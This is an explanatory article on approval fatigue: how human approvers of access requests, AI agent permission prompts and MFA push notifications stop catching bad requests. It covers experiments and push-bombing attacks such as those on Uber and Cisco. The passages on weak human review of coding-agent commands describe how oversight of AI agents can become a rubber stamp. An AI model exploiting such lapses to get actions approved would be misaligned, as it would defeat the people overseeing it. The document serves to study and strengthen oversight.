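# Approval fatigue and the erosion of request-and-approve access controls

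## How request-and-approve access works and what it asks of the approver

Under request-and-approve access control, a person gets access to something sensitive only after someone with the authority to decide approves the request. Software companies use it to protect live systems and customer data. Police officers follow a version of it when they ask a judge for a search warrant, and people who use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) take part in another when they are prompted to allow a command. The idea is older than computing. The most secure vaults need two people with two keys, and Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) uses this example to argue that AI developers should put "two-party control" around their own systems.

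Request-and-approve access depends on the approver, the person or program that grants or refuses each request. Approval fatigue is the decline in a human approver's attention as requests accumulate. At its worst, it leads to rubber-stamping, or approving requests without examining them. Rubber-stamped requests look the same in the records as examined ones, so an organisation can lose the protection of review without noticing.

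### One request, from start to finish

Suppose an online shop has charged some customers twice, and an engineer wants an hour's access to the production database, which holds the live orders, to find out why. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a commercial tool for this situation. An administrator first sets up an "entitlement", which specifies who may request access, which permissions they can get, how long a grant can last, whether they must give a reason, and who, if anyone, must approve. The engineer requests one hour under that entitlement and gives the number of the support ticket about the double charges as the reason. The tool emails the approvers, and a colleague reads the request and approves it. The tool then adds the permission to the engineer's account and removes it after an hour, or sooner if the engineer gives it up.

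If nobody answers within 24 hours, the request lapses. Microsoft sets the same limit in its equivalent tool, and a requester who still needs the access has to file again. A successful request leaves a log that shows an auditor who had the permission and when, what reason they gave, and who approved it.

Organisations can make the approval process stricter or looser. Google's tool allows two successive levels of approval, with up to five approvals at each. It lets a program act as approver, for instance by checking the ticket number against the ticketing system. For emergencies, an administrator can let selected staff in without approval.

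The alternative is standing access, which a person holds all the time without asking. An engineer with standing access to the database just logs in. Microsoft once ran its own cloud administration this way. Privileged roles in its Azure cloud were "always elevated", according to the archived page *Using Azure AD Privileged Identity Management for elevated access*, before the company adopted just-in-time access, which a person gets on request and loses after a set time. Microsoft now describes a policy of "Zero Standing Access" for its Microsoft 365 office software. Staff who want to update the service or see customer data must justify the request and get an authorised manager's approval.

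Giving up standing access makes sense even if the staff are trustworthy. In the chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues ask how many of the commands that people type by hand during an outage are one typo away from making it worse. People also fall for phishing emails, and a thief who gets into an account can do whatever its owner can do at that moment. If the owner holds powerful permissions for only one hour a week, the thief usually won't have them.

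Just-in-time access reduces the danger from idle permissions, but it also creates the workload that tires approvers out, because people must repeatedly request access they used to hold. Forty engineers who each ask once per working day will send about 10,000 requests a year. Microsoft found it infeasible to provide and remove access by hand at its scale and automated the job, but by its own description a manager still has to approve requests.

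### What an approval can do

Barrett and colleagues list several benefits of involving a second person, who may prevent a mistake or a breach of policy. Bad actors may hold back, since an employee risks disciplinary action and an outside attacker risks detection. An attacker has to compromise a second person or write a request that looks innocent enough to be approved. Investigators get a record to work from afterwards, and customers may feel more comfortable. Apart from reassuring customers, an approval has three functions: it can stop a bad request, deter people from making one, and leave a record.

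Fatigue most directly damages the first function, stopping bad requests. To stop one, the approver has to examine that particular request when it arrives and see what is wrong with it. An approver who is no longer paying attention can't do this, even if the policy requires it.

Deterrence lasts longer, because it depends on what the requester believes about the approver. An employee tempted to look up a former partner's account may be put off by the thought that a colleague will read the request, even if the colleague stopped reading requests months ago. But that belief is fragile among people who work together, because they find out who approves every request.

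Approval fatigue does the least damage to the record, because software writes the log entry whether or not anybody read the request. Even so, a log can be nearly worthless. Barrett and colleagues note that if an engineer opened an unrestricted session on a machine, an auditor cannot tell from the record of the session what the engineer did in it. Free-text reasons are also hard to check in bulk, so Google has staff attach a structured reference, such as a customer case number. A program can then test whether the data someone opened belongs to the customer who opened the case. Someone still has to review the logs, and the same chapter warns that audits can themselves become rubber stamps.

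A log of unexamined approvals also puts a name beside each decision. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, the most critical failure of poorly designed oversight is that it can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. An approver with 200 requests waiting and one line of text about each is in roughly that position.

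### What an approver needs in order to judge

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system must meet to be effective. They need causal power (they can change the outcome), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation), self-control (they can decide on an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk). None of these conditions is specific to AI, and they apply fairly easily to people who approve access requests.

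Most of what an approver needs falls under epistemic access, starting with knowledge of the exact action and its effect. "Access to the orders database for one hour" lets the requester read a single customer's record, but depending on the permission it may also let them copy or delete every record. An approver who grants such a broad permission is judging the requester's character rather than a specific action. Barrett and colleagues recommend building administrative tools out of small, narrow operations, partly because a second person who approves one narrow operation can be much more confident about what they are authorising.

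The approver also has to judge whether the requester needs the access. According to Microsoft, when one of its support engineers asks to enter a customer's systems, the request includes the customer organisation's name, the service request number, the expected start time, the estimated duration and the service concerned. An approver can use these details to look up the service request, see whether the problem is real, and ask whether the work should take as long as estimated. But these details don't show which messages or files the engineer will open.

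An approver also needs competence and time, because information is no use to someone who cannot interpret it or has no time to read it. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it works through the other conditions, but they doubt that an overseer without it could be effective. Time pressure can undermine both knowledge and causal power. Their discussion of self-control comes closest to approval fatigue. They argue that oversight of a fleet of self-driving vehicles is ineffective if the work is so uneventful that a normal person cannot stay focused. This can happen even when the overseer is well informed and means well.

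The approver must also be free to refuse. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who feels unable to reject a suspicious request because it comes from a manager, or from somebody standing over their desk. They advise checking, before building any such system, that both the technology and the social dynamics allow someone to say no. They also suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team after the fact, and having someone independent audit a share of approvals. Sterz and colleagues observe that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. An approver who can approve with one click, but must explain a refusal to a waiting colleague, has a similar incentive not to refuse.

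The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a similar test in law. Under *Meaningful human involvement*, its publication on automated recruitment, a human decision counts only if the person can really influence the outcome and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". One case study describes a hiring manager whose software scores candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human made the click. Because the same manager can examine some cases and rubber-stamp others, human involvement has to be assessed for each decision, even when the organisation has a capable approver.

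Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the terms "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions vague because different settings demand different amounts. Their conditions can help an organisation find out why an approver is failing, but they can't predict how many bad requests a particular approver will miss.

Tiredness is only one of several reasons approval loses its value. When there are too many requests, approvers run short of time, and their attention weakens through habituation (a fading response to anything repeated) and the low-prevalence effect (people miss rare targets more often than common ones). Some approvers have plenty of time but lack the information or skill to judge. In self-approval, the requester, or something the requester controls, approves the request. Standing exceptions are lasting rules that let a whole class of requests through, often created because someone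 was tired of being asked. An attacker can also flood an approver with requests, needing only one careless approval.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing alone

People who suspect rubber-stamping usually point to the approval rate, the share of requests that the approver approves. It is easy to compute from the log, but it is almost useless for judging whether the approver stops bad requests.

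Two approvers can have the same approval rate but catch very different numbers of bad requests. Suppose that 10 of the forty engineers' 10,000 requests are bad, meaning that a well-informed approver would refuse them. One approver reads carefully and refuses 300 requests, including all 10 bad ones. The other 290 are legitimate but unclear in some way. A second approver refuses 300 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the second catches 3% of the bad ones on average, or 0.3 of the 10, and has about a three in four chance of catching none.

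The approvers differ in their catch rate, which is the share of the requests they should refuse that they actually refuse.

| Approver | Requests refused | Bad requests caught (of 10) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 300 | 10 | 97% | 100% |
| Random, refuses 3% | 300 | 0.3 on average | 97% | 3% |
| Perfect | 10 | 10 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random, refuses 30% | 3,000 | 3 on average | 70% | 30% |

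The perfect approver has the highest approval rate of the four. The approver with the lowest rate looks strict, but blocks nearly 3,000 legitimate requests and approves seven of the ten bad ones.

A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the share of requests that are bad, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of good requests that the approver wrongly refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

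Here *p* is 0.001. If *f* stays fixed, an approver who goes from catching nothing to catching everything lowers the approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all of the change in the approval rate comes from *f*, which measures how often the approver blocks legitimate work.

Requesters also choose what to submit. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears US government requests for intelligence warrants in secret, denied 11 of the 33,900 requests it received between 1979 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.97%. Critics have taken this as proof that the court is a rubber stamp. Clarke argues in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that applications take considerable resources to prepare, and that government lawyers who have filed thousands of them know what the judges will reject, so they have little reason to file applications that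 would fail. The court also indicates how it is likely to rule before the government files its final version. Over three months in 2013, 24.4% of matters changed substantively because of the court's inquiries or actions, and a request that is revised and resubmitted still counts as an approval.

Clarke's argument is good, but it depends on requests taking effort to make and on the approver having predictable standards. An engineer can file an access request in a minute, and a colleague who approves everything gives nobody a reason to hold back. A company with a 99% approval rate therefore can't defend that rate as easily with Clarke's argument, though nearly all of its requests may simply have been legitimate.

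Hardly anyone reports the catch rate, because computing it requires knowing how many bad requests there were, including those the approver let through. An approved bad request looks like any other approval in the log. It is discovered only if somebody traces harm back to it or an auditor happens to pick it out. Auditing a sample is of limited help. The random approver in the example approves 9,700 requests, of which about 10 are bad. A sample of 300 will contain 0.3 bad ones on average. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, an auditor would have to re-examine about a quarter of all the approvals and recognise the bad request on sight, which the approver failed to do.

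Testers get around this by planting requests that should be refused among the real ones and counting the refusals. Because they know the right answers in advance, they can calculate the catch rate directly, at least for the kind of bad request they planted and the people they tested. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. It also reports a separate planted test in which paid participants refused a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%.

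## Experiments on repeated warnings and rare threats

Even a diligent approver with enough time can stop catching bad requests. Psychologists and security researchers have measured two effects that could cause this, habituation and the low-prevalence effect. They could both arise with access requests, since most requests look alike and very few are bad. But the experiments mostly tested students, clinicians and people searching pictures for hidden objects, and a colleague approving access may behave differently.

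### How fast attention falls

Habituation is a form of learning. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it, and they unconsciously compare later warnings with that model. If a new warning matches, they rely on the model and look less closely at the warning itself. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier on Security, 2015) quotes the abstract of a brain-imaging study that found a "dramatic drop" in activity in the brain's visual processing centres after only the second exposure to a warning.

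*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked the decline over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each. These included 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed in appearance, each shown four times. They also saw pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day. The new pictures let the researchers distinguish habituation from tiredness, because a tired person would respond less to everything, including new images.

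Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings repeated. Participants also made fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), averaging 9.1 on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Within a day, each repeat lowered the number of fixations by about 0.25, so it fell by about 0.75 over four showings. A night away from the warnings restored about half of that loss. By the fifth day, the brain scans no longer showed significant recovery.

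The changing warnings had a symbol, a red background, or an animation that made them jiggle or grow. Each repeat within a day reduced fixations on these warnings by 0.20, compared with 0.31 for the warnings that stayed the same, so attention still fell, but about a third more slowly.

### Three weeks of decisions

A person who pays less attention to a warning may still recognise it at a glance and refuse. To see what people do, Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students not to install any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions, and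 they risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

The researchers had planted the dangerous permissions, so the share of these apps that students refused measures how often they caught the threat. That share fell from 87% to 55% among the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among the 47 whose warnings kept changing. In the researchers' statistical model, each warning a student had already seen lowered the odds of refusing the next dangerous app by about 2.7% if the warnings stayed the same and 1.2% if they changed. The odds roughly doubled after a break of at least a day, though this result was only just statistically significant.

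This is worrying for access control because the task was so easy. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day and had no backlog. Threats weren't rare, since about 37% of the warnings listed a dangerous permission, and to spot one a student only had to read a short list and remember four phrases. Even so, after three weeks the students with unchanging warnings were installing nearly half of the apps the researchers had told them to avoid.

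Students may have learned that the warnings were empty, rather than become habituated to them, because nothing bad happened when they installed a dangerous app. Vance and colleagues reply that students with changing warnings also came to no harm, yet kept refusing more often than those whose warnings stayed the same. This shows that appearance matters, but not how much of the decline in both groups was due to habituation. The two explanations are also hard to separate for approvers, who often see no harm after approving a bad request.

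Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments, two of them in the field, on how people used to ordinary notifications respond less to security warnings, even when they can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different from notifications or required a different response. An approver who gets access requests in the same inbox as newsletters and calendar invitations may therefore be partly habituated before the first request arrives.

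### Repetition and workload

The best evidence that being busy does not cause approval fatigue comes from medicine, where software interrupts clinicians with reminders and drug warnings that they can accept or override. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

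The researchers compared two explanations. If clinicians suffer from overload, they should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. If they become desensitised, they should respond well to a new alert at first and less well over time.

The number of patient visits a clinician had per year made no detectable difference to the share of reminders they accepted. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, which the researchers defined as the same clinician getting the same alert for the same patient within a year. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats.

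For access approvals, this suggests that a busy manager may cope better with ten distinct requests than a less busy one does with ten copies of the same request. But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who happened to receive different numbers of alerts, so something else about those clinicians or their patients could explain part of the difference. They also measured how often clinicians accepted alerts, not whether those decisions were correct. A doctor who dismisses the same reminder for the third time may be right to do so, and the researchers treated repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which would be surprising if simple overload were the explanation.

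The desensitisation explanation had less support. Ancker and colleagues tracked six new reminders across 46 clinicians and found no steady decline in acceptance. This seems to conflict with the app-store experiment, and with an earlier study they cite, in which doctors' responses to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The clinicians may have habituated to reminders of this kind long before the six new ones appeared. The typical clinician accepted only about 19% of reminders, so acceptance had less room to fall. Monthly averages would also hide a drop within the first few exposures.

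More recent work on hospital alerts hasn't settled whether volume causes alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and collected data at a single point in time, so it can't establish that volume was the cause. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff told interviewers that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. An access request that interrupts a colleague's work has the same disadvantage, even when requests are rare.

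### Why people miss rare threats

An approver who examined every request afresh could still miss the bad ones because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of objects. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also took less time to decide that nothing was there when tools were rare.

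People can miss a much larger share of targets when the targets are rarer. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* examined millions of trials of a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Bad requests in the earlier example of forty engineers are as rare as the second group, at one in a thousand, or 0.1%.

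Researchers have also found the effect in text-based work, which is closer to reading a request than searching a picture is. In 2018 Sawyer and Hancock gave participants a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, some of which were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common. As a filter removes more attacks, the person behind it becomes worse at catching those that remain, which the researchers call a "prevalence paradox". A program that blocks obviously bad access requests would have this side effect, while one that approves obviously good requests would do the opposite, since bad requests would make up more of what the approver sees.

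When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they say that one is present. This change in their decision threshold, rather than a lost ability to tell targets from other items, usually explains why they miss them. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, distinguish this threshold from a second one, which governs how long people search before giving up. Rarity affects the second threshold too, so people also spend less time searching.

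A simplified model shows why the first threshold moves. Suppose that every request gives the approver some level of suspicion. Good requests average 0 on this scale and bad ones average *d*, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The approver refuses anything above a threshold *t*. If *p* is the share of requests that are bad, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes in total is

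*t* = *d*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d*

With *d* = 2, which represents a fairly good judge, the results are as follows.

| Share of requests that are bad | Threshold | Bad requests missed | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 99% | 0.0004% |

When bad requests are rare, an approver who tries only to be right as often as possible will approve nearly everything, even if their ability to spot bad ones hasn't changed. Real searchers also miss more targets when targets are rare, but not nearly all of them; Wolfe and colleagues found a 30% miss rate.

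The model gives a missed threat and a needless refusal equal weight, which is clearly wrong for a customer database. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the best threshold at one bad request in 1,000 goes back to about 1.0. The approver then catches about eight of the ten bad requests among the engineers' 10,000, but also refuses almost 1,600 good ones, which no company would tolerate for long. Better information is more promising because it increases *d*. With *d* = 4 and the same weights, the approver misses only 2% of bad requests and refuses about 230 good ones.

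### The role of feedback

The low-prevalence effect depends heavily on feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people looked for road hazards or identified abnormal blood cells. Participants became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people broadened their idea of the target as it became rarer. For example, Levari and colleagues found that people shown fewer and fewer blue dots began to call purple ones blue.

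Approvers rarely find out whether they made the right decision, and on these results alone, an approver with no feedback might not show the effect at all. The feedback they do get is mostly about wrong refusals. A colleague who needed access and was refused will complain within minutes, whereas a bad request that got through usually draws no complaint. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) attributes the shift in threshold to people trying to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. If that's right, an approver who hears only about false alarms, which here are refusals of legitimate requests, will keep approving more. Nobody in these experiments received feedback of quite this kind, so the prediction is untested.

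### Remedies researchers have tried

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and other researchers to counter the low-prevalence effect. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help them find rare targets, and neither did having two people search together. The second failure should worry organisations that add another approver to make a request safer, since both approvers face the same long run of legitimate requests. The only method that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare ones, but it also produced more false alarms. Testers who plant bad requests among real ones would be doing something similar.

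Letting people correct their answers has had mixed results. Some misses happen because searchers get used to answering "no" and press the button too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff found that people often caught these mistakes when they could change their last answer. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe gave people a harder task, finding guns and knives in realistic baggage, people still missed more weapons when weapons were rare, even though they could correct their answers. An "undo" button might therefore help only those approvers who realize they clicked too soon.

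Researchers have mostly tried to counter habituation by redesigning the warning. In 2007, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón moved the buttons to random positions, and people ignored these warnings less often in risky situations than conventional ones. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues worked on dialogs that make genuine risks harder to ignore, and their experiments with online workers show how strong habituation can be. Vance and colleagues report that the 2013 experiment showed people the same dialog in rapid succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its message changed. In 2014, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. An approver who has seen "read access to orders" thirty times could easily miss the one request for "delete".

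The changing warnings in the app-store experiment have the best evidence of any of these designs. After three weeks, their catch rate was 21 percentage points higher than that of unchanging warnings. Approvers do their job for much longer than three weeks, though, and students were still getting worse when the experiment ended. Changing how a request looks also doesn't add missing information, so a request containing only "database access, one hour" is no easier to judge when it jiggles.

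### Whether accountability protects approvers

An access approver has more at stake than a student installing apps, because the approver's name goes in the log and a serious mistake could get them fired. It's reasonable to expect approvers to try harder.

Even professionals with a great deal at stake show the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence of it in both trained radiologists and airport security officers. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher who tested the effect in breast screening suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. According to the article, people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect, and telling yourself the search is important doesn't fix it.

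Incentives still make some difference. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect. A person's role may matter too. In Ancker and colleagues' data, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, although both groups accepted less than 1% of them. Accountability might therefore help if approvers gain something by catching a bad request, but in many workplaces it mainly makes refusing a good request awkward.

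Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón also worked on "audited" dialogs, which tell users that someone may check their answers. This remedy is the closest to an approver's situation because it aims to change what people expect to happen to them rather than how the warning looks. In their review of the experiment, Vance and colleagues give a result only for the randomised buttons.

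## Sign-in prompts on phones and the attacks that flood them

Push approval is a form of multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for proof of identity besides a password. The user confirms a sign-in by tapping "approve" on a phone notification. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the usual sequence. The user enters a username and password, the sign-in service sends a notification to an app on the user's phone, and the user opens it and accepts. The service refuses the sign-in if nobody responds within a time limit, usually between 30 seconds and a few minutes.

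The account's owner decides whether to approve each prompt. This looks easier than most access decisions, such as whether a colleague needs a database, because the owner only has to know whether they have just tried to sign in. But the phone shows a prompt whenever anyone enters the right password, so a thief who has the password can generate prompts at will. CISA calls this attack "MFA fatigue" or "push bombing" and warns that hundreds of prompts can arrive in a short period. Some people press "accept" by mistake or to make the prompts stop, and others assume that one of the prompts must be genuine.

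Owners also see little about the sign-in they are approving. Some apps show an approximate location and a network address, while others have shown neither. Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications*, point out that nothing in a simple prompt ties it to a particular sign-in. If the owner and a thief sign in within moments of each other, two similar notifications appear and the owner may approve the thief's. If the owner's sign-in then fails, they may assume it was a glitch and try again.

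### The intrusions at Uber and Cisco

In September 2022 an attacker broke into Uber's systems through a contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker tried to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, until the contractor accepted one.

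From there the attacker got into several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions on internal tools, including Google's office software and the messaging service Slack. They posted a message to the whole company, apparently downloaded some internal Slack messages, and took information from the finance team's invoice management tool. While still investigating, Uber said it had not seen any access to the systems that run its apps or the databases that hold customers' payment details and trip history. In August 2023 a London jury found that an 18-year-old member of the Lapsus$ hacking group had carried out the attack, and prosecutors put the damage to Uber at nearly $3 million (Insurance Journal, 2023).

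Uber hasn't said how many prompts the contractor received or whether the attacker also contacted them. The person who claimed responsibility gave a slightly different account, saying he had texted an employee while posing as corporate IT and persuaded them to reveal a password, according to HALOCK's *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again*. Vice's *The Uber Hack Shows Push Notification 2FA Has a Downside* reports that he also described triggering several prompts.

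The attack on Cisco, which the company discovered in May 2022, relied more on phone calls. Cisco Talos (2022), the company's security research group, reported that the attacker took over an employee's personal Google account, where the browser had stored the employee's Cisco password. The attacker then sent push requests, and the employee reported several calls over several days from people who claimed to represent support organisations the employee trusted. The employee eventually accepted a request, though Cisco does not say how many were sent either.

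That acceptance let the attacker into Cisco's virtual private network, which connects remote staff to internal systems. The attacker registered their own devices to approve later sign-ins, gained administrator privileges, and reached the domain controllers, the servers that check users' passwords on a Windows network. They took employees' authentication data and the contents of one online folder, which Cisco described as not sensitive. Cisco found no evidence that they had reached critical systems such as those for product development.

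Both victims resisted for a while. If Uber's contractor had received 20 prompts and accepted only the last, their catch rate would have been 95%, well above that of the students in the app-store experiment. That rate still wouldn't have protected Uber, because the attacker could keep asking and needed only one approval. The approval also covered far more than the contractor could have judged, since it gave the attacker a signed-in account, which they used to reach other accounts and tools.

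### How often people accept

The best-known acceptance rate comes from *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022). Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. By "simple" he meant that users can approve the request without entering anything from the sign-in screen.

A 1% acceptance rate is a 99% catch rate, which sounds excellent. But an attacker with many stolen passwords can try many people. If each person has an independent 1% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one of *n* people accepts is

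1 − 0.99ⁿ

This probability is 63% with 100 targeted accounts and 99% with 500. The attacker needs a working password for each account, so targeting 500 at a single company would be hard, but 69 are enough to raise the probability above 50%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because people at the same company share the same training and warnings. If half of all companies had an acceptance rate of 2% and the other half zero, the average would still be 1%. But an attacker who tried 100 accounts at a randomly chosen company would succeed 43% of the time rather than 63%.

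The 1% figure is hard to assess. Weinert attributes it to "our studies" and gives no sample size. He doesn't say whether Microsoft sent test prompts or counted real attacks, whether the users were signing in at the time, or how much the rate varied between companies. TechRadar's *It's time cyber security understood human behavior and acted accordingly*, an opinion piece by a security vendor's sales executive, still used the figure as a heading in 2026.

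Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* draws on 15,000 push attacks that the team behind Duo, Cisco's sign-in product, catalogued between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them. This could be compatible with Weinert's rate, since he counted only first requests and one of Duo's attacks could include several. If each of five requests had an independent 1% chance of being accepted, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 4.9%. But Talos doesn't explain how Duo identified the attacks, and the data would omit any fraudulent sign-in that nobody recognised.

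| Accounts attacked | Chance of at least one acceptance at 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

The Duo data also suggest that "fatigue" is a misleading name for most of these attacks. Most users who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. In the United States, attempts peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people sign in for the day. Talos concludes that attackers tend to send each person a few prompts and then move on. Someone who approves a fraudulent prompt while signing in has mistaken it for the one they were expecting, rather than being worn down by repeated requests.

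Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues tested this situation in a small laboratory study. Participants signed in to an emulated account, and the researchers sent a second, fraudulent prompt at about the same time. Participants accepted 68% of the fraudulent prompts that didn't imitate their own sign-in details and about 99% of those that did. These rates are much higher than Duo's, partly because every attack coincided with a real sign-in. The participants also had no real account to lose. But they were generally young, educated and comfortable with technology, so other users might do worse.

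Legitimate prompts probably make people more likely to accept fraudulent ones, through the same habituation seen in the warning experiments. *DuoLungo* (2026), a usability study of Duo, found that users commonly complained about repeated daily prompts, even though each sign-in took only 7.82 extra seconds on average. It recommends sending fewer prompts and making the "approve" button inside the notification work reliably, so that people don't have to open the app. Fewer prompts should help people pay attention to those that remain, but a more reliable button also makes it easier to approve them without looking.

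### How number matching works

With number matching, the user has to type a number from the sign-in screen into the phone. In Microsoft's version, the sign-in page shows a two-digit number after someone enters the correct password, and the service completes the sign-in only if the user types that number into the app. Each attempt produces a new number.

Number matching ties the approval to one sign-in. When a thief triggers a prompt at 3 a.m., the number appears only on the thief's screen. The account's owner can't approve the request by tapping a button half asleep, and a random two-digit guess has roughly a 1% chance of being right. Sending a hundred prompts doesn't show the owner the number. Number matching therefore prevents blind approval even when the owner isn't paying attention, which a more noticeable warning can't do.

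The typing is essential. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) tested a similar design in which both screens displayed a code and the user tapped "approve" if the codes matched. Each of the 65 participants completed 24 sign-ins in random order. The researchers simulated an attack in half of the sign-ins by showing different codes on the two screens.

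Participants approved 97% of the legitimate sign-ins and 49.6% of the attacks. Neither the length of the codes (four or six characters) nor the device used to sign in (a computer or the phone itself) made a significant difference. People who ignored the codes would have approved about 97% of the attacks too, so the codes helped a little more than the researchers suggest when they describe the detection rate as close to chance. But the codes helped only when people compared them, and just 41.5% of participants said they always did.

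These participants knew about two-factor sign-in, had practised with the codes, and faced an attack in every second trial. Attacks on most real accounts are far rarer, and the low-prevalence effect could make owners even less likely to notice a mismatch. Owners can't skip the comparison if the app requires them to type the number.

Weinert reports that number matching, together with extra information in the prompt, "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks" in Microsoft's studies of live customer environments. He doesn't say how many customers or attacks the studies covered, and he reports only the combined effect of the two measures, not how much each contributed.

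### After Microsoft made it compulsory

Microsoft began enforcing number matching for all Authenticator push notifications in 2023. Users could not opt out, although a few older systems did not enforce it, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*. Such a large change would have allowed a useful comparison of how often users approved fraudulent prompts before and after, but the public evidence is much weaker. Microsoft's claim of elimination dates from before enforcement, and the 5% figure comes from Duo's product rather than Microsoft's.

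Incident reports show that fraudulent prompts continued to work. The underlying cause of 25% of the incidents Talos responded to in the first quarter of 2024 was a user accepting a fraudulent push. According to Cisco Talos (2025), sending such pushes was also the second most common attack on MFA in 2024, after trying common passwords across many accounts. These figures don't show that number matching failed, because many organisations use other sign-in products and may still have allowed simple approvals. The figures also come from organisations that called Talos for help or used Cisco's products.

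According to AttackCost's *MFA fatigue*, a November 2023 CISA and FBI advisory on the criminal group Scattered Spider cited public reports that the group sent employees repeated prompts until they pressed "accept". More recent warnings from security companies focus on attackers who call employees and guide them through the sign-in. Number matching is much less effective against this method than against repeated prompts.

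### Callers and fake sign-in pages

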